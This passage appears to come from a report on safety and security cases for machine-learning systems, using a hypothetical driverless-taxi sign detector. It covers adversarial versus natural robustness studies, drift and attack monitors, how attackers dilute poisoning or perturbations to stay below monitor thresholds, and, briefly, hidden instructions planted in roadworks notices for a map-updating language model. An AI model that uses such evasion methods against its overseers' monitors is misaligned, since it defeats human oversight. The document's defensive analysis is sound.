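If a sign detector that resists attack always coped with ordinary change, or the reverse, the taxi company could save money by running one set of tests and citing the results in both arguments. Researchers have compared the two abilities in hundreds of image models. Models trained to resist attack often handle noise and blur better than ordinary models, but they tend to do worse in fog, in low contrast and against unfamiliar backgrounds.

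### Effective and relative robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 models that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They tested the models in 213 conditions, which they describe as 100 times the scale of earlier work. In the synthetic conditions, a program had blurred the photographs, added noise or fog, or altered them slightly to fool the model. The natural conditions used unaltered photographs from new sources, such as ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in varied rooms.

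Comparing accuracy on the new photographs alone would be misleading, because a model that does well on the standard test usually does well on a new one too. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a line to the results of ordinary models. It gives the accuracy β(x) to expect on the new photographs from a model that scores x on the standard test. Effective robustness is a model's distance above that line:

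ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one. Training a model to resist attack can lower both figures and still move it above the line. Relative robustness guards against this by comparing the hardened model f′ with the same model before hardening:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Suppose detectors that find 99% of signs in the taxi company's home city usually find 96% in a second city, and detectors that find 95% at home usually find 90% (all figures here are invented). The company's detector finds 99% at home and 96% in the second city. After adversarial training, it finds 95% and 92%. Its effective robustness is 92 − 90 = 2 points, because it finds 2 points more in the second city than detectors with the same home score usually do. But its relative robustness is 92 − 96 = −4 points, and it now misses twice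 as many signs in the second city as it did before the training.

Few of the real models did well on both measures, and results on synthetic changes were poor predictors of results on natural ones. One natural test used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to attack. A model's resistance to attack therefore did not help predict how it would do on the new photographs.

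Two video data sets were an exception. For each chosen frame, the test took the model's worst answer among about twenty neighbouring frames. Attack-trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one data set and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense, since picking the worst of many nearly identical frames is close to what an attacker does. But among models of one common design, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points, so the attack-trained models still made more mistakes than the models they would have replaced. Citing only effective robustness in a safety case would make this loss look like an improvement.

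One attack-trained model avoided this loss on a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, gaining 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of relative robustness. In general, though, only more varied training data helped across several natural tests, and it did not help much. The best such model reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports a similar pattern in 55 models: extra training data improved natural robustness, but among models of the same design, those more resistant to attack tended to have less natural robustness.

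How well synthetic tests predict losses on natural photographs also depends on which corruptions they include. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six groups, putting two together if training on one also helped with the other. They then built many small test sets and checked how well each predicted a model's loss of accuracy on natural photographs. With six corruptions from only two groups, the average correlation with losses on ObjectNet was 0.70. With one corruption from each of the six groups it was 0.76, and with three from each it was 0.80. These figures are not comparable with the 0.24 above, because they are based on the plain drop in accuracy, without adjusting for how good each model was to begin with. Still, the taxi company would probably learn more from one blur, one tilt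 and one change of colour than from three kinds of blur.

### Errors in noise and errors under attack

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the two research fields are working on essentially the same problem. Their reasoning is geometric. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Random noise that changes each number by a typical amount σ moves that point about σ√3072, or 55σ, in a random direction.

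The simplest kind of model, a linear one, divides this space with a flat boundary. Suppose noise carries the picture across the boundary, and so causes an error, with probability μ. The distance from the picture to the boundary is then

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If μ is 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is only 0.23 away. The noise moves the picture about 5.5, but almost all of that movement runs parallel to the boundary. An attacker who heads straight for the boundary needs less than a twentieth of the distance. A model that makes even 1% errors in noise is therefore open to attacks too small for a person to notice.

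Most of the test pictures that Ford and colleagues measured lay about as far from an error as the formula predicts, even though real networks are not linear. Training on attacked pictures also reduced errors on noisy ones, and training on noisy pictures gave moderate protection against attack. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) reports that, across 6,466 network designs, accuracy under attack correlated relatively strongly with accuracy under every corruption except changes in contrast.

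Ford and colleagues had found the same exception. At the most severe loss of contrast, their attack-trained model got 55.3% of pictures right, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary model. It also did much worse in fog. A detector hardened against tape might therefore be the wrong one to use in fog.

Even resistance to noise can be fragile. Ford and colleagues trained a model on noisy pictures, and it was 57% accurate in heavy noise. Its accuracy fell to 10% when they tested it on compressed copies of the same noisy pictures, although a person would struggle to see the difference. A camera supplier could make the same kind of ordinary change by switching on compression to save bandwidth, without telling anyone.

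*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that ordinary errors and errors caused by attacks are the same. The study used an artificial visual task with known right answers and almost unlimited training data. Ordinary errors clustered near the true boundary between categories, where people also find the pictures hard. Attacks succeeded almost everywhere, often on pictures that no person would get wrong. But when the attacker could use only pictures that the task might have produced, attack errors fell by 90%, and most of the remaining ones were also near the boundary.

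The overlap between the two kinds of error seems to depend on how much freedom the attacker has. An attacker who can alter the camera's digital output pixel by pixel can cause errors that tests with mud and rain would never reveal. One who puts tape on a sign has less freedom, because the camera has to photograph the result like any other object. But a taped sign is still not quite an ordinary picture, since few signs in the training data have tape on them.

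### A broken defence that still helps

A defence can fail against attackers and still be useful. Adversarial logit pairing trains a model to give similar outputs for a picture and its attacked version. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) showed that a network trained this way classified only 0.6% of pictures correctly when the attacker was aiming for a particular wrong answer.

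Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested the same defence on changes that nobody had designed to fool the model. They made short sequences in which a picture gradually tilted, brightened, blurred or picked up noise or snow, and counted how often the model changed its answer from frame to frame. With the defence, the model changed its answer 41% less often. This does not conflict with Engstrom and colleagues' result, because they measured the worst case and Hendrycks and Dietterich measured average performance. A security team would be right to give this defence no credit, but the safety team might still want it, which is Qi and colleagues' point about safeguards that take little effort to add.

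Ford and colleagues examined several other defences that researchers had already defeated, such as compressing or randomly resizing the picture, and found that none improved accuracy in noise. They suggest testing in noise as an easy check on any claim to have stopped attacks. Failing the check is a reason for suspicion, but the check can be wrong in both directions. Adversarial logit pairing helped with noise but still failed under attack, and Ford and colleagues mention a model for handwritten digits that resisted small attacks without doing any better in noise.

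### How attack training can make the background matter more

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) offers an explanation for losses on natural photographs. It distinguishes core features, which determine the right answer, from spurious features, which tend to accompany it but don't determine it. For a stop sign, the red octagon is a core feature and the white line painted on the road in front of it is a spurious one.

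Suppose a simple detector adds a score for the octagon, weighted by w₁, to a score for the painted line, weighted by w₂. If the attacker can change both scores, but the squares of the changes can add up to at most ε², the attacker can shift the total by at most ε√(w₁² + w₂²). That maximum is ε with all the weight on the octagon (1 and 0), and 0.71ε with the weight split equally (0.5 and 0.5). Adversarial training therefore makes the detector rely more on the painted line. When the taxi service opens in a city that paints no lines, the detector loses half of its evidence.

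The result depends on the threat model. If the attacker can change each cue independently by up to ε, the largest shift is ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). This equals ε for both detectors, so splitting the weight between the cues does not protect against the attack. Moayeri and colleagues show that training against attacks of this kind favours a spurious feature only when that feature varies on a larger scale than the core ones, so that the same ε disturbs it less.

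They found the predicted pattern in 20 attack-trained models. Under noise and blur, which affect an object and its background alike, the models lost about as much accuracy as their lower standard scores would suggest. They lost more than that on ObjectNet, where the usual backgrounds and viewpoints are missing. In another test, replacing the backgrounds with ones from random categories cut the accuracy of one strongly attack-trained model by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary model of the same design. This partly reconciles the results of Ford and colleagues, whose corruptions left the background in place, with those of Taori and colleagues, whose new photographs often changed it. It also suggests that attack training is more likely to help the taxi cope with a dusty lens than with a new city.

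*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) identifies conditions under which the trade-off disappears. Training on altered examples can make a model rely less on a spurious feature if that feature accompanies the right answer often but not nearly always. It can help even with a very strong spurious feature if the core feature is easy to learn. That is mildly encouraging for stop signs, which road authorities design to be easy to recognise. But the proof is for linear models and the experiments use artificial data, so the company would still have to test its own detector in the second city.

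### Newer models, same split

Recent results are also mixed. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which connect pictures with text. Several were versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures to descriptions, trained further to resist small alterations computed to cause errors. These versions scored 34.17% on unaltered photographs that earlier models had got wrong, lower than standard CLIP. People get about 90% of such photographs right.

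The hardened versions also did worse than standard CLIP, at 31.6%, on photographs of objects with misleading words stuck to them. Protection against one kind of attack thus came with greater weakness to another and to difficult ordinary pictures. The exact scores don't predict performance on a typical street, because the unaltered photographs were chosen for their difficulty. The comparison between hardened and standard models is more informative. A newer family of models, SigLIP2, did better than both in nearly every test.

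Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, report large benefits from attack training in medicine.

| Pictures | Condition | Ordinary model | Attack-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | Clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| Retina scans | Corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |
| Tissue slides | Clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue slides | Corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |

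On retina scans, the attack-trained model scores 10.3 points lower than the ordinary model on clean images and 33.2 points higher on corrupted ones. If a clinic's bad scans resembled the corrupted images in the test, the attack-trained model would be the better choice once bad scans made up more than about 24% of the total. Mouton and colleagues used small images and computer-generated corruptions, with no scans from another hospital. They also did not train the ordinary model on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, attack training did not give the best result even on corrupted images.

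Models that connect pictures with text also remain weak to ordinary change. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found them highly sensitive to changes in a picture's geometry and to resampling, which happens whenever software resizes an image.

### Attack tests in bad weather

The company also has to ask whether the results of its attack tests still hold after ordinary change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this on 706 attack-trained models in *OODRobustBench*. They attacked each model on its usual kind of picture, then on pictures from other sources or with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Average accuracy under attack fell by 18 and 20 points in two groups of models for small pictures, and by 27 points in models for ImageNet. In the group with the 18-point average drop, it fell by 30 points with fog and 32 with changes in contrast.

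The model with the best score in that group withstood attack on 70.7% of its usual pictures but only 44.4% of the changed ones. One training method lost 46 points under a type of noise where the average model lost 9. The models' ranking changed less than their scores, since those that resisted attack best in the original conditions usually did so in the new ones too. A company can therefore use attack tests in good weather to choose between candidate detectors, but it can't use the resulting scores to estimate how well they would resist attack in bad weather.

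Suppose the 300 failed attempts to fool the sign detector all took place on dry afternoons. The upper bound of 1% on the chance of success then applies only to dry afternoons, and an attacker can wait for fog. The security team therefore needs the same list of weather, lighting and road conditions as the safety team, and it has to repeat its trials in those that seem most likely to help an attacker.

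### What an assessor can carry over

Failures under one cause are better evidence about the other than successes are. Most of the detector's recorded failures happened with a low sun behind the sign, so the security team should suspect that an attacker could produce a similar glare with a lamp. Conversely, if testers find that a dark diagonal strip hides a sign, the safety team should look for ordinary things that cast or leave one, such as lamp posts and torn posters, and count them. The test shows that the failure is possible, but the team needs the count to estimate how often it is likely to happen without an attacker.

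This gives teams with linked arguments specific findings to exchange. A single argument can hold the same findings, but the team writing it would still have to label each success with the cause it covers. The detector reported the sign in time on 29,982 approaches, which is not evidence that it resists tape. Nor are the 300 failed attacks evidence that it will recognise signs in another city. Several studies found a link between resistance to attack and resistance to noise or blur, so an assessor might accept good results under attack as weak support for a claim about either. But direct tests with noise and blur are cheap, so a company has little excuse for leaving them out.

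Any step that hardens the detector produces a new detector, so the old ordinary test results no longer apply. The company should repeat those tests and report the results separately for each condition. In the invented figures below, 2% of approaches normally take place in fog.

| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in clear weather | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Misses in fog | 0.2% | 0.9% |
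| Overall, with 2% fog | 0.053% | 0.057% |
| Overall, with 30% fog | 0.095% | 0.298% |

Over a normal year, the two detectors miss almost the same share of signs, and both meet the company's limit of 0.1%. But in a month when 30% of approaches are foggy, the hardened detector misses about three times as many signs as the limit allows. An assessor who saw only the yearly average and a good result from the attack trials would have no warning of this.

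The evidence for these links and trade-offs comes from models that process images. The language model that updates the taxi's map from roadworks notices has different weaknesses, so correlations measured on photographs don't support claims about it. Its ordinary tests would include notices that are very long, clumsily worded or in other languages, while its attack tests would include notices with hidden instructions written by people who know how the company filters notices. A good result on the long and foreign-language notices should count only towards the safety claim until someone has also run the attack tests at those lengths and in those languages.

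## Whether monitoring can tell change from attack

Tests before launch can't cover everything the taxis will meet, so the safety case also depends on monitoring in service. Monitors can often show that the sign detector's inputs or results have changed, but they are much worse at showing whether somebody intended the change. The company can choose a safe first response without knowing this, but it usually needs to know before it retrains the detector or returns to normal service.

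### How a drift monitor works

A drift monitor compares recent data with data from a time when the system worked well. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, describes one for models that screen the text people send to a language model. For the sign detector, the same steps might look like this (the figures are invented):

1. Reference window: the company stores the detector's confidence scores from 100 approaches in normal service and never updates them.
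2. Live window: the monitor keeps the scores from the latest 100 approaches and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
3. Test statistic: for every possible score, the monitor compares the share of each window at or below it. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. If 10% of the reference scores and 35% of the live scores are at or below 0.9, and no other score gives a bigger gap, the distance is 0.25.
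4. Threshold: when nothing has changed, two windows of 100 unrelated scores differ by more than 0.23 only about 1% of the time, so a distance of 0.25 raises an alarm.
5. Response: the taxi slows down, asks for a lens cleaning or sends its images to an engineer.

The threshold of 0.23 suits a single comparison, but this monitor makes a new comparison after every approach. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 streams without any shift, recorded the largest distance in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

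The size of the window matters too. At 6,000 approaches a day, the whole fleet fills a window of 100 approaches in 24 minutes, but each of its 60 taxis takes a full day. A monitor that pools the fleet's scores will barely respond to one dirty lens, while a monitor for each taxi may take hours to detect it. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows improved detection in aerial photographs, but that slow decisions could make a monitor less useful on a drone.

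*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called SafeML to traffic signs. SafeML instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one set would have to move to match the other. If a film of dirt darkens every pixel by 12 brightness levels, the distance is 12. The monitor then draws many random samples and counts how often one lies at least as far from the training images as the new input does. If that happens no more than 1% of the time for red, green or blue, the monitor marks the detector's answer as unreliable.

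### Monitors that wait for the right answer

These monitors all work without checking whether a sign was really there. They can react quickly, but they may also raise an alarm over a harmless change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, the inputs change but the predictions may stay good, because the training data include many young adults and their risk is easier to predict. A shift to much older patients could cause errors. So could a new microbe that is especially severe in children, even if the patients' ages stay the same.

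Other monitors track the model's errors. The one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the model's average loss and aims to raise an alarm only when performance has become too poor. To measure errors on the road, the taxi company's staff would have to watch recordings, perhaps days later. The map of expected signs is a quicker but imperfect check.

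Error-tracking monitors can also point to the wrong remedy. *What Changed?* (2026) tested several on a stream in which only the inputs had changed. Their alarms wrongly implied that the model needed retraining.

Prinster and colleagues run an input monitor alongside one that uses outcomes. The outcome monitor adjusts to mild shifts in the inputs instead of raising an alarm. If it raises an alarm while the inputs look normal, a concept shift is the likely explanation. They call this root-cause analysis, but it identifies the kind of shift, not whether someone caused it. It would group tape on a stop sign with nightfall, since both are covariate shifts, and it would not distinguish dishonest labels from a real change by the road authority in what the signs mean.

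### False alarms over time

Suppose the company runs 20 independent tests every day, on brightness, blur, confidence and so on, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm that day is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

In a month when nothing changes, engineers would therefore investigate false alarms on five or six days. Tightening each test's threshold to 0.05% would cut the daily chance of a false alarm to 1%, but the tests would then miss more real changes. SafeML's three colour tests have the same problem. With one image per approach and a 1% threshold for each colour, the fleet would get between 60 and 180 false alarms a day, depending on how closely the colours vary together.

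Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. The population stability index, a common measure that sorts data into bins and compares the counts, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. KS tests raised false alarms on less than one day on average and caught strong drift on up to 90% of the days it was present. Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely raised an alarm without drift and did so only slightly more often with it. Singh writes that stricter thresholds reduced false alarms, but the published counts for these statistical tests are the same under both thresholds.

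Even a 1% daily chance of a false alarm adds up to a 97% chance of at least one over a year. Sequential tests limit the chance over the whole period, and Prinster and colleagues explain how with a bet. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that new images are stranger than the reference images. For each new image, let *p* be the share of images at least as strange. In a simple version of the bet, each new image multiplies her money by 1.5 − *p*. If nothing has changed, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the multiplier averages 1 and she can't expect to get richer. If dirt on the lens makes every *p* about 0.1, her money grows by a factor of about 1.4 each time and passes 100 after 14 images.

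The company raises an alarm when the bettor's money reaches 100. If nothing changes, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee makes detection somewhat slower. The betting test in *What Changed?* raised no false alarms but took about 20% longer to detect drift.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) controls the average time to a false alarm instead. A new gambler joins at every observation, and the alarm sounds when the gamblers' combined money reaches a set amount. With that amount at one million units and 6,000 approaches a day, the average wait for a false alarm would be at least about 167 days. As data arrive, the gamblers can also change their guess about what has shifted. On three real data sets, including one from software that writes up doctors' appointments,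 these adaptive monitors found shifts faster than fixed ones with the same rate of false alarms.

These guarantees assume that unchanged data behave like independent draws, but street images do not, because pictures from one foggy morning resemble each other. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set thresholds on shuffled data and then ran its monitors on two real streams in their natural order. Between 68% and 99% of runs gave a false alarm. Setting thresholds on data in natural order removed the false alarms, but the monitors then detected almost nothing.

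Leong's results show a similar gap between the laboratory and real use. The monitor detected 86.8% of shifts, on average about 40 inputs after they began. But on mixed traffic like that of a real service, it gave 5.4 times as many false alarms unless Leong recalibrated it. The shifts were also large, since most of the new inputs were harmful prompts and the reference prompts were harmless.

Monitors may also be least reliable in the worst conditions. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested a warning signal for driving models under sensor noise. As the noise went from mild to severe, the share of unsafe events it caught fell from 78.7% to 63.3%, and the share of normal samples that set off false alarms rose from 4.1% to 27.1%. The test compared each noisy image with a clean copy, which a car on the road wouldn't have.

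### What attack monitoring looks for

A drift monitor checks the data, while attack monitoring also checks who supplied it and how. Access logs record who changed the firmware, the labels or the map. Provenance records show where each training picture came from and who labelled it. The security team can also search for known attack patterns, such as a sticker design posted online, and for repeated probing. For example, someone who submits 40 roadworks notices that differ by a few words may be trying to find out what the map's language model will accept.

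Coordination is another clue that a change is an attack. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending in updates. *STAR-FL* (2026) reports that poisoned updates resemble each other more than honest ones do, because the attackers share a goal.

Searching for known attack patterns can detect only attacks whose patterns are already known. *AD²* (2026) sorts a driving system's camera images into four classes, one for normal images and three for particular attacks. It has no class for ordinary faults, so it would have to classify an image from a cracked lens as normal or as an attack. The company's logs also have gaps, since they don't record the engineer testing tape patterns on her own copy of the detector.

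An adaptive attacker can also keep the disturbance small. If she alters one image in ten, the underlying KS distance shifts by at most 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.23. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, measured how such dilution affects a test for attacked images in a batch. In batches of 50, the test detected the attack 65% of the time when the attacker had altered 10% of the images, and 15% of the time when she had altered 5%. At 2%, it raised an alarm no more often than on clean images. When the attacked share halves, a test needs roughly four times as much data to compensate.

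The effect of tape on a single sign would be even more diluted. If the fleet serves 300 junctions equally, 20 of its 6,000 daily approaches pass that sign, or 0.3%. A monitor for the whole fleet would miss the effect, but one that groups results by junction would quickly detect repeated mismatches between the camera and the map there. It still couldn't tell whether a vandal had altered the sign or a branch was blocking it.

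### When each cause looks like the other

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, describe attackers who feed in false data to imitate drift, and who may want the system to adapt to a change that hasn't happened or to adapt too slowly to one that has. Many drift detectors have a warning level, at which the system starts storing recent data, and a drift level, at which it replaces the model with one trained on that data. If attackers have poisoned the stored data, the drift alarm causes the system to switch to a model trained on it. Korycki and Krawczyk concluded that existing detectors could not tell real drift from drift faked by attackers, and proposed a more robust detector.

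Slow poisoning is even harder to notice if the monitor's reference data keeps changing. Suppose a dishonest labeller raises the share of wrong labels by 0.1 percentage points a week. A monitor that compares each week with the last measures a change of only 0.1 points, although the total reaches 5.2 points after a year. Kuang and Xia (2026) make the general point in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that adding new data to the reference after a change contaminates it and can weaken later evidence. A fixed reference would reveal the total, but it would also trigger alarms for seasonal changes and new sign designs.

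A security monitor can also easily mistake ordinary change for an attack. When a stadium concert ends, thousands of people open new accounts within an hour, request nearly the same route and try again when no taxi comes. Because their requests are so similar, the monitor could take the accounts for fakes controlled by one person.

| What the monitor reports | Ordinary explanation | Hostile explanation | Records that might decide |
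|---|---|---|---|
| The camera keeps missing one sign | A branch has grown across it | Someone has taped it | Footage from earlier taxis |
| New labels disagree with old ones | The road authority has changed the sign | A labeller is dishonest | The name of the labeller for each picture |
| Every image has slightly different reds | The supplier has updated the firmware | Someone has tampered with the firmware | The update's signature and the access log |
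| New accounts arrive in a rush | A concert has ended | Someone is probing the service | Payment records and the events calendar |

Most of the useful records in the last column are not images, so a better image monitor would not replace them. Even good records may not be enough to tell change from attack when both are present. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested an altered stop sign in strong sun glare and in heavy fog. A company that stopped investigating after finding the glare would miss the alteration.

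### Measured attempts to separate them

Zhou, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their test checks for any difference between distributions, whether or not an attack caused it. They therefore also tried it on an ordinary shift, using newly collected photographs of the same kinds of objects. The test's two components flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of the ordinary batches, and both flagged all of the attacked ones. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds so that only 1% of ordinary batches were flagged, both components caught over 99% of the attacked batches.

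This result is encouraging, but the ordinary shift was mild and the attacker did not try to fool the monitor. A taxi company would have to set its thresholds to tolerate fog and snow, and an attacker could hide within that tolerance. In a separate trial, where the attacker knew the test and tried to evade it, the test caught 44.8% of attacked batches, while a rival method that judged images one at a time caught none.

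Other detectors have similar limits. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.43% accuracy for an attack detector under ordinary random noise, but that figure does not cover fog, snow or compression. In *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) could separate attacked from clean pictures fairly well, but the signal collapsed when the pictures were JPEG-compressed at a quality setting of 70. A supplier that compresses the camera's images could therefore accidentally disable the taxi's attack monitor.

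Confidence scores can be misleading. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that an attacked image looks more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Treating low confidence as suspicious scored 0.023 against the strongest attack, because the attack made the model very confident in its wrong answer. Checking whether the answer survived small changes to the image scored 0.73. An adaptive attacker could evade that check, but doing so made the attack succeed less often, so the check was still of some use.

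Monitoring can also mistake something innocent for an attack. An attack detector trained on simulated data in *Shapes are not enough* (2026) labelled some real, clean data as hostile. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that a natural weakness in a clean model may look like a planted backdoor. If the sign detector fails on yellow squares because it has seen so few, someone searching for backdoors could accuse an honest labeller.

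Electricity companies have had to tell faults from cyberattacks in solar panels and batteries. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, explain that anomaly detectors show that something is wrong but not what caused it. To find the cause, analysts combine physical measurements with computer logs by hand, which takes a long time. Ahsan and colleagues automate part of this by tracing how a suspicious measurement passed through the control software. They tried the method on five case studies, which are too few to give an error rate. One of them explores how the method could name the wrong cause.

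### How often a warning of attack is right

Suppose the taxi company had a classifier that labels each alarm as an attack or an ordinary change. It catches 90% of attacks and wrongly labels 5% of ordinary changes as attacks. Suppose also that 10 out of 1,000 alarms come from attacks.

| | Labelled "attack" | Labelled "ordinary" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attacks | 9 | 1 |
| 990 other alarms | 49.5 | 940.5 |

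The classifier labels 58.5 alarms as attacks on average, and 9 of them are attacks, so the label is right about 15% of the time. The label is still useful because the security team can start with about 59 alarms instead of 1,000. But a company that called the police or accused a labeller every time an alarm got this label would usually be wrong.

Catching every attack would raise the share of flags that are real attacks only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to 65%. The company should therefore first find out how often a classifier flags ordinary fog, firmware updates and concerts, which a test on clean, familiar images won't show.

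The result also depends on the share of alarms that come from attacks. If attacks caused 100 of the 1,000 alarms, two-thirds of the same classifier's warnings would be right. The company can't measure that share in advance, and an attacker can change it. She can also learn to evade the classifier. If there were 10 attacks per 1,000 alarms and it caught only 45% of them, 8% of its warnings would be right.

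### Responding before the cause is known

The simulated vehicles of Arshadizadeh and colleagues can respond without first diagnosing whether an input is unfamiliar or hostile. They use SafeML's output, speed and distance to choose among six states. The state for a critical failure of perception covers both kinds of input, and in it the vehicle stops relying on the sign classifier and changes to a simpler form of cruise control. Inderjeet Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, describes a monitor that withdraws permission to act when bad events become too frequent, whatever the cause. Singh reports that it cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, although the system also carried out fewer tasks.

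| Response | Does the company need the cause first? | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and rely on the map | No | The map may be wrong too |
| Stop the taxi | No | The taxi may block a junction, or stopping it may be the attacker's aim |
| Restore an older version | Not always | The older version may fail on new signs or contain the same backdoor |
| Retrain on recent pictures | Yes | The pictures may be poisoned |
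| Return to normal service | Usually | The attacker may still have access |

Falling back has drawbacks even when it is safe. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found that several monitors gave so many false alarms that the automated driving functions would often have to disengage. A driverless taxi has nobody to take over, so the company needs a fallback it can use many times a week without creating new dangers.

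Restoring an old version is a sensible first step if the trouble began just after an update, because it undoes the faulty change, whether careless or malicious. It won't help if the road authority has introduced a new sign, since the old version is no better at recognising it. If someone has been poisoning the labels for months, the company has to find out when that started before it can choose a clean version. Engineers should therefore save the current model and its logs before replacing anything.

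Lasting repairs depend on the cause. The company might need a new lens or more pictures of a new sign after a fault, but after an attack it has to shut out the attacker, replace any stolen keys and check everything the attacker could have changed. Ahsan and colleagues warn that operators who mistake an attack for a fault often recover badly and leave the system more vulnerable. Mistaking a fault for an attack wastes time, as when Cloudflare's engineers at first thought a fault in their own system was an attack.

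A single argument can therefore describe the alarm and the first response once for all causes, but it still needs separate evidence of how well the monitor detects each one. Two linked arguments could also share the monitor, with each alarm going to both teams. If only the safety team received an alarm, the access logs might be gone before the security team asked for them.

The alarm may also mean that parts of the safety case no longer hold. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) attach searchable tags to each piece of evidence so that engineers can find what a change has made invalid. If all the evidence still holds, they only update the stored figures. If some has failed, they try to repair it, for example with new data. If that is impossible, people have to restructure the argument. When new labels start to disagree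 with old ones, a search for "labels" would bring up the test on 30,000 recorded approaches as well as the training pictures. The company can then stop relying on that test while it finds out whether the cause was a new sign or a dishonest labeller.

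## Incidents caused by ordinary change

Nobody meant to cause any of the four incidents described here. They began with a power cut, a pandemic, glare and dust on American roads, and a chatbot update released as people were starting to ask for more personal advice.

### Driverless taxis in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. When a car's software is uncertain whether to go, the car requests confirmation from a remote operator and waits for a reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests that replies were delayed, and some cars were left waiting at junctions.

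The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator and the city transport agency's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car in the way |
| About 3 pm | Waymo's own buildings lose power, and it starts recalling cars |
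| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of stalled cars reach their peak |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars when it describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car after the remaining 60 or so. The city identified 42 separate incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks it missed many because its staff were busy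 with the emergency.

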